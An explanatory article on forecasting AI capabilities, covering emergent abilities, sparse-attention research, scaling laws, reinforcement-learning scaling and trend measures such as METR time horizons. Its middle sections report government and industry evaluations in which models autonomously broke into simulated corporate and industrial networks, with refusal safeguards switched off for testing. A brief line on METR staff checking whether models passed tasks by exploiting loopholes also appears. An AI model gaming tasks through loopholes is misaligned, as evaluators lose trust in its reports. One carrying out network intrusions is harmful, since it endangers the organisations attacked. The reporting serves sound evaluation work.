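In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, compares this sort of sensitivity in neural networks to that of the weather, which follows fixed laws but responds enormously to tiny differences in its starting state. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing one of a network's starting numbers by about one part in ten billion altered the trained network as much as replacing all of them. He thinks the debate over metrics misses the point, because abilities come from the joint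 behaviour of a vast number of simple parts and nobody can work them out from the parts one by one.

The analogy explains why prediction is hard but doesn't help much in making predictions. It also fits poorly with recent work in which researchers traced a sudden ability to a few parts of the network and then made it appear early.

### A jump traced to attention patterns

Most language models are transformers, which process text with a mechanism called attention. At each position, the model gives a weight to every earlier token, and tokens with more weight have more influence on what it computes next. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of weights. A pattern is sparse when nearly all the weight falls on a few positions.

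In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that sudden abilities appear when attention heads learn the particular patterns a task needs. They used Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved at 154 points during training. They took five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size, and searched the saved copies to find when each model acquired a skill.

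The simplest skill was copying. The researchers gave a model a string of text, then the same string without its last token, and counted the skill as learned when the model's most probable next token was the right one. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though models of the same size learned at different times depending on the random seed.

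The answer in this test is one token long, so small errors cannot multiply across tokens. Baherwani and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right token, which has no threshold for credit. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This is the best evidence so far that at least some jumps still appear when the metric is changed.

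To test whether attention was the cause, they took the last saved copy of the model before the jump and forced up to sixteen of its attention heads to use the patterns from the copy just after the jump, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Most of the missing performance appeared immediately. The copying task needed two kinds of head working together, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. The earlier model evidently had most of the other machinery in place while its answers were still wrong. This is one reason some researchers look for warning signs inside models instead of in their scores.

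The same was true of three other skills, among them continuing a numbered list and identifying who received something in a sentence about John and Mary. In the latter, an attention head that had put much of its weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

Nobody knows the ideal pattern for a task in ordinary language, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which they knew it. In one, a network sees 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more. Each new bit depends on whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits is odd or even. The three positions stay fixed throughout training, but the network has to find them. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the missing bit can always flip the answer. The network therefore gets little feedback on its progress until it has found all three, and the error falls in sudden drops, one for each set of positions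 it learns.

The difficulty depended on how many bits the network had to search and how many of them mattered. When each answer depended on 8 of the 16 bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. With 32 bits, networks failed on nearly all but the simplest patterns. When the researchers guided the heads towards the correct positions, even the 8-of-16 version took fewer than 1,000 steps to learn, and the sudden drops disappeared. A second task used a simple rule about neighbouring cells. Lengthening the input without changing the rule turned a smooth learning curve into an abrupt one, and lengthening it further stopped learning altogether.

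This helps explain how abilities can appear abruptly while pretraining loss falls smoothly. If a model acquires thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, their average will look smooth. The design of a network also affects when the jumps come, which suggests a limit on forecasting from old curves. More attention heads sped up learning on both artificial tasks. MLP-Mixer, a different design, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the task about neighbouring cells.

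It is unclear how far this applies to the abilities that worry governments. The tasks were elementary, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, was more than 400 times as large as the largest model in the experiment. Baherwani and colleagues also found that a model may learn to copy one string long before it learns to copy another. Scores averaged over hundreds of examples would therefore rise more gradually than the score on a single example. A broad ability such as breaking into a computer network probably draws on many such skills, so it may improve more gradually than any one of them.

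### Claude Mythos Preview and abilities nobody trained for

Anthropic made the best-known recent claim about an unplanned ability. In April 2026 it said that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit security flaws, and that these abilities had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. It described the model as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws.

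Outsiders have little evidence about the first part of the claim, since only Anthropic knows exactly what it trained the model to do. The explanation is plausible because a security flaw is a kind of programming mistake, so a model that gets better at understanding code should get better at spotting flaws. If Anthropic is right, a developer cannot prevent the ability by leaving hacking exercises out of the training data, and will have to test for it in any model that is good at programming.

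But an ability that nobody trained for may still have been foreseeable. Anthropic did intend to improve the model's coding, and AI systems had been getting better at security tasks for years. The size of the improvement, however, could have surprised an informed observer, and there is outside evidence on this.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the two skills separately. For exploiting known flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on tests of an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models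 scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, so more searching could account for much of the rise. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

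One half of the "leap" was a large step on a steep trend. The other half may have already been present in older models and gone unfound because nobody had paid for the search. A lead of seven months is serious if defenders need nine months to repair their systems, but it is much less sudden than an ability appearing from nothing.

Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also fit a steep trend. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level security exercises before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. In a later comparison, summarised in dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, well above Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%) and GPT-5.4 (52.4%) but close to GPT-5.5 (71.4%).

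The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, consists of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The ability appeared suddenly if only full completions are counted, but the average number of steps completed rose less abruptly, from 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22 for Mythos Preview.

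Much of the contrast between no complete successes and three in ten could come from a moderate gain in reliability. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure. A model that succeeded at each step 95.3% of the time would complete 16 steps on average, and all 32 in about 22% of attempts. Halving the failure rate per step would raise the success rate to 97.6%, and the model would then complete 22 steps on average, and all 32 in 46% of attempts. The real shares of complete successes, none and 30%, were both lower. Some steps may be harder than others, or the difference may be due to chance, since ten attempts are too few to tell.

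A later version of the same model did even better. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on the institute's results, says that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The first version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its score of zero didn't show how well it could handle industrial systems.

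### The December 2026 network test

By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the AI Security Institute's hardest range, a simulation of a company that does sensitive research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

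The builders of the institute's earlier ranges deliberately included a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no such route, and its builders spent five months on it, following many of the practices that companies use to defend themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

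Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No human defenders were watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, although they still had no passwords or other login details. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies. They matter less for the comparison between models, unless the extra access helped the newer ones more.

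Some of the jump from never to always almost certainly comes from scoring a long chain of steps as pass or fail. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a success rate above roughly 78%. But twelve straight failures are consistent with a 5% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail all twelve runs more than half the time. If the true rates were 5% and 78%, and the break-in needed 32 equally hard steps (a number chosen for illustration), the success rate on each step would have risen from about 91% to about 99.2%.

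That difference is only eight percentage points, but it would mean the failure rate on each step fell by a factor of eleven. On these assumptions, the scoring rule explains why the change looks so abrupt, but reliability must still have improved by a very large amount. A measure of how far Sol got before it failed, like the step counts for The Last Ones, would make the comparison firmer. Such a count is harder to define for Zero Energy, because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps.

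*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, shows more clearly what changed by comparing Astra with Sol on single tasks and on complete scenarios. The average success rate on single tasks rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. The success rate on complete scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. This pattern is expected when moderate gains in the parts add up over a long chain, and it is much less abrupt than the result on Zero Energy.

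But that can't be the only explanation. If a scenario consisted only of those single tasks, a model with perfect scores on them would complete every scenario, and Astra completed 59%. Complete scenarios must also test something else, perhaps planning or recovering from mistakes. Another possibility is avoiding detection, since Astra barely improved on Sol there, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had no human defenders to evade, so it did not test that skill much.

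The institute thinks the models had gained something new because both Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools for themselves, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A model that does this may have acquired a new skill rather than just made fewer mistakes. But earlier ranges contained a planted route, so models needed less original research there, and some might have been capable of it without showing it. Thesis9 adds that, according to the institute, Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts.

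Pass-or-fail scoring also hides progress once a model always passes. Both Astra models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a substantial change for anyone deciding how quickly defenders must respond.

Some were more surprised than others. The institute had raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and still expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cyber capability, and in August it already suspected that Astra might reach "Critical", the next level up. A model can qualify as Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

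## Predicting test scores from model size and training compute

A developer planning a large training run can first train a family of much smaller models and extrapolate from them. Engineers do this mainly to decide how to spend a budget, but a safety team can use the same calculation to forecast test scores before the large model exists. The forecaster predicts the large model's pretraining loss and then converts that loss into a score on a particular test. The loss predictions are usually accurate, and most of the error comes from the conversion.

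### From small models to a predicted loss

The most widely used formula for the loss, according to Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of tokens of training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The constants a and α describe how quickly a larger model reduces the loss, and b and β do the same for more data.

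The developer trains small models with various values of N and D, records the loss of each, and finds the five constants that best fit the results. The formula then predicts the large model's loss from its N and D. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the developer can also work out which combination of size and data gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of operations.

Suppose α and β are both 1/3. Making the model eight times as large then halves a/N^α, and using eight times as much data halves b/D^β. If e is 1.7 and the other two terms are each 0.4 for a small model, that model's loss is 2.5. A model eight times as large, trained on eight times as much data, needs 64 times as much compute and has a loss of 2.1. Another 64-fold increase in compute lowers the loss only to 1.9. Each such increase reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, but a forecaster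 can calculate the result in advance.

### From loss to a score

Forecasters often use an S-shaped logistic curve to convert loss into a score. In the curve's simplest form, accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀))), where L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as the loss falls. For multiple-choice tests, forecasters add constants for the score from guessing and for the highest score a model can reach.

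With a slope of 20 and a midpoint of 2.0, the example above gives these results:

| Training compute, relative to the small model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.005% |
| 64 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 1.9 | 88% |
| 262,144 | 1.8 | 98% |

Halving the remaining reducible loss barely changes accuracy at first, then raises it by 76 percentage points, then barely changes it again. A small error in the predicted loss therefore has little effect on the predicted accuracy at either end of the curve, but a large effect in the middle. If the forecaster predicts a loss of 2.05, the curve gives an accuracy of 27%. If that prediction is off by less than 3%, the accuracy could be as low as 12% (at a loss of 2.10) or as high as 50% (at a loss of 2.00).

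The curve itself may also be wrong. Suppose the best of the small models has a loss of 2.3. Its accuracy would be 0.25% if the curve's midpoint were 2.0 and 0.03% if it were 1.9. In both cases the model would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the small models' scores would barely help the forecaster tell which curve is right. But a large model with a loss of 2.0 would score about 50% on the first curve and 12% on the second, so its score would be uncertain even if the forecaster predicted its loss perfectly.

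Multiple-choice tests make scores harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 35%. If the wrong options get 30%, 20% and 15%, the model answers correctly, but if they get 40%, 15% and 10%, it doesn't. A forecaster who knew exactly how the probability of the correct answer would grow would still have to predict how the rest would be split among the wrong ones.

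### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known public test of such forecasts. The company used a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. It fitted the formula to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, it predicted the model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate.

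OpenAI also forecast coding ability on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions, by extrapolating from small models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is easier to extrapolate than the pass rate itself. A function passes only if every part is correct, so its chance of passing is a product of the probabilities of getting each part right. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so steady gains on each part produce a steady gain overall.

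The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

OpenAI did forecast a useful skill of GPT-4, but could do so only for problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. The method therefore can't forecast abilities that the small models lack entirely, which are the ones a safety team most wants to know about early. Outsiders also could not repeat the forecast, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret.

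Hindsight Neglect was an exception to this pattern. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on, and accuracy on it had fallen as models grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted a drop in accuracy instead of a rise.

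### How often the relation between loss and score is smooth

Forecasts succeeded on HumanEval and failed on Hindsight Neglect, but these two cases don't show which outcome is more typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough as loss fell to fit a simple formula. Scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. The tasks were all commonly used tests and were not selected for being hard to predict.

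The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. When researchers compare models trained on different collections of text, they need a common sample to measure the loss on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared to do better at a given loss when the researchers measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on a sample of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do better instead, although the models and their test scores were the same.

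Results also varied between laboratories. Ten of the tasks appeared both in Gadre and colleagues' study and in one by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues show three of these on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's study but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two teams had formatted the questions differently, and Gadre's team had offered fewer answer choices. A developer therefore can't assume that a published curve applies to its own version of a test.

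The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, so it doesn't measure the share of all abilities that can be forecast. Some of the irregularity came from limited data. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson and colleagues found no trend because their models' losses were too similar, but Gadre and colleagues found one with a wider range of models. A sudden rise may also follow an S-curve that a forecaster could extrapolate with enough data points in the right places. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques might solve some of these problems. Until then, forecasters have to establish that a task scales smoothly before relying on a forecast, which they can't do for an ability that no small model has.

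### Using models that already exist

Forecasters can get more data by using models that other developers have already trained, as Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024 with "observational" scaling laws. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few underlying factors can account for most of the differences between models, and a forecaster can use those factors in place of size or compute. This avoids the cost of training a new family of small models, but the models in the sample differ in many ways besides scale.

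In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a developer could hope for from a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98% of the models' scores. With 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, for example, the curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

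They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped moderately.

Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could attain on the hard problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based only on size would have missed almost all of the improvement in mathematics, which must have come from better data and training methods. The check also covered only amounts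 of compute that the earlier models had already used, so it shows that the curves often hold for later models of familiar scale, but not how well they would predict the scores of a model larger than any before.

### More flexible formulas

Hu and colleagues trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. NeuNeu uses a model's test scores from the first 20% of its training run, and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. The researchers trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested it on new runs, including some of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

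Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, while logistic curves were off by 3.56. The logistic curves used the true future loss, so all of their error came from converting loss into scores. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, NeuNeu was off by 2.0 points and the logistic curves by 3.6, hardly better than the 3.9 from always guessing the average score of the training runs.

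About 90% of the improvement came from using the history of scores instead of a fixed curve, and 10% from the detailed probabilities. This suggests that the early part of a run contains useful information that the loss alone does not. NeuNeu predicted which of two training runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. It also gave a range with each forecast, which was supposed to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time.

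NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of a training run, so a developer can't use it before training starts. For a run lasting several months, that could still leave time to prepare safeguards. But the researchers tested it on tasks where the model picks from a set of answers, and scores on tasks such as writing a program or breaking into a computer network may follow a different pattern. Most of NeuNeu's advantage also comes from the history of a model's scores, which would be all zeros for an ability that is absent throughout the first fifth of training.

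In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) used a much more flexible formula. It can take several quantities at once, such as model size, data, training steps and the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model), and it allows the curve to bend sharply at several points. They fitted it and the alternatives to smaller runs, then compared the predictions with the results of larger runs. The new formula was the most accurate in 14 of 23 image-recognition cases and 8 of 9 language cases. The standard formula for L(N, D), which they tried only on some of the language cases, was never the most accurate.

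Their most informative test used a puzzle similar to Baherwani and colleagues' bit task. Only 4 of the puzzle's 40 bits matter, and networks again improve suddenly after hundreds of training steps without visible progress. The formula predicted the improvement accurately, which shows that sudden changes can be predicted. But each point on the curve was an average over more than 100 networks with different random seeds, and no company could afford to train a large model anywhere near that many times.

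Caballero and colleagues then simulated data with no noise, as if they had trained infinitely many networks. The forecast was still wrong unless some of the data lay close enough to the bend. This limits every method that fits curves to scores. If the nearest small model is too far below the point where an ability appears, a better formula won't help, and the forecaster needs larger test models or a different kind of evidence.

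### What reinforcement learning changes

N and D describe only pretraining, not the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI's compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 100,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, only 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Two models with the same predicted loss can now differ widely in capability, depending on how much reinforcement learning they received after pretraining.

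Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this stage and settled on an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In the largest experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 hours of processor time. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest.

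That result is impressive for a stage of training that had seemed hard to predict, but the forecast extrapolated to only twice the compute, whereas OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extrapolated by a factor of a thousand or more. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling depended on details of the method. With one training method, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Methods that looked better at small scale sometimes had lower ceilings, so a company that changes its method between models has to fit the curve again.

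It is also hard to find the ceiling from a short run. Suppose the score starts at zero, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 hours and B is 1. A forecaster who has only the first three results below could fit them equally well with a straight line that gains ten points each time compute doubles:

| Hours of processor time | S-curve with a 60% ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 20% |
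| 10,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 48% | 50% |
| 80,000 | 53% | 60% |
| 160,000 | 56% | 70% |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two training runs of Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both curves fitted almost perfectly, and nothing in the results showed which one each run would follow. The researchers then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

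Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on subjects outside their training. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but much less so for programming and planning. The same mathematics training moved the scores of Qwen and Gemma, an open model from Google, in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Abilities that a developer did not aim for are therefore harder to forecast at this stage than intended ones.

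### Whether pretraining loss still helps

Pretraining loss may still help predict a model's test scores even when much of its ability comes from later training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

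For a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics. A developer who knows the amount and method of reinforcement learning could therefore forecast the loss from the pretraining, then the final score from the loss.

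On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model choose good moves that it already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, so a test between the two stages would have found little sign of them. Chess is a single game with an exact check on every move, whereas a general-purpose model learns from many kinds of task with less exact rewards.

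Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that the choice of score can determine whether a forecast is possible. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average points did not grow smoothly with compute, so the researchers used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. They treated each game level as a match between two agents, won by the one with more points. The ratings then rose steadily with compute, and the researchers could extrapolate them to runs a hundred times as large.

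In Starpilot, ten times as much compute raised the agent's rating by about 240 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means the larger agent would beat the smaller one on roughly 80% of levels. Like a forecast of pretraining loss, this result helps in planning a training run but does not show which parts of the game the larger agent will master. Zheng and colleagues also found that in Craftax the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

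### Computing power at answer time

A forecast of a single score for a model has to state how much computing power the model may use on each question, because longer reasoning or repeated attempts can raise the score.

Suppose one model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the others, while another solves each problem one time in ten. With one attempt per problem, the first scores 50% and the second about 10%. With 100 attempts per problem, the first still scores 50%, but the second solves nearly all of them. The ranking after many attempts depends on problems that a model solves only rarely, and an average score from single attempts doesn't show how many of those there are.

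Reinforcement learning can move single-attempt and many-attempt scores in different directions. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after training, allowing either one attempt or 1,024. Most often, and especially in mathematics, training raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, mathematics training raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A forecaster with only single-attempt data could not have distinguished these cases.

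The length of the reasoning also matters during training. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. The fitted curve correctly predicted that it would overtake the model with the shorter limit. Caballero and colleagues' formula can include computation at answer time as a variable, and they report accurate extrapolations with it. So the effect can be forecast, at least in experiments where the researchers choose how much computation the model uses per answer, though users make that choice after release.

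## Predicting from trends over time and from expert judgment

Scaling formulas need a model's size and training compute, which companies often keep secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. An outsider can still plot each new model's score against its release date and extend the line. This method ignores how the models were built and assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. Forecasters most often apply it to METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They also ask experts, who can consider factors that the trend leaves out.

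### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, so it reflects the task's difficulty rather than how long the AI system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR first times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

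The model then attempts each task six times, and staff check whether it passed any by exploiting a loophole. METR fits an S-curve to the results, which has this form:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its 80% horizon at about one hour. A curve through those two points has a k of about 0.56 and gives these chances:

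| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 3 hours | 68% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 32% |

The curve is so shallow that a small change in the results changes the horizon a lot. If the model's chance on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, and k stayed the same, its horizon would be about 17 hours. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about eleven seconds or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many very short tasks, which are hard to design and time.

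At its 50% horizon, a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers a wider range of tasks by combining benchmarks, 37 by Todd's count in spring 2026. No single benchmark can compare models over many years, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score close to 100% on easy ones.

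The solution comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values of θ, b and a that best fit all the results. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

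This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 88%. If a is 1, the newer model is two units more able. On a hard test, the newer model scores 12% and the latest model scores 50%, so the latest is two units above the newer one and four above the old one.

Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers have no natural unit. The August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A rise from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 140 to 150, so a straight line on the ECI doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily.

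The choice of benchmarks also matters. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch's own index put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. But a reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so the conversion may have caused much of the disagreement.

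### How the trend has changed

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its tasks the following January. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased their number from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time then depended on both the tasks and the starting date:

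| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures fall from top to bottom because newer models improved faster. Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models were the same. This effect does not show in the top row because METR kept the original estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

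Epoch AI checked whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, using each to predict the next six months, and repeating this with later dates. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models (with time horizons on a logarithmic scale). Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen over time predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

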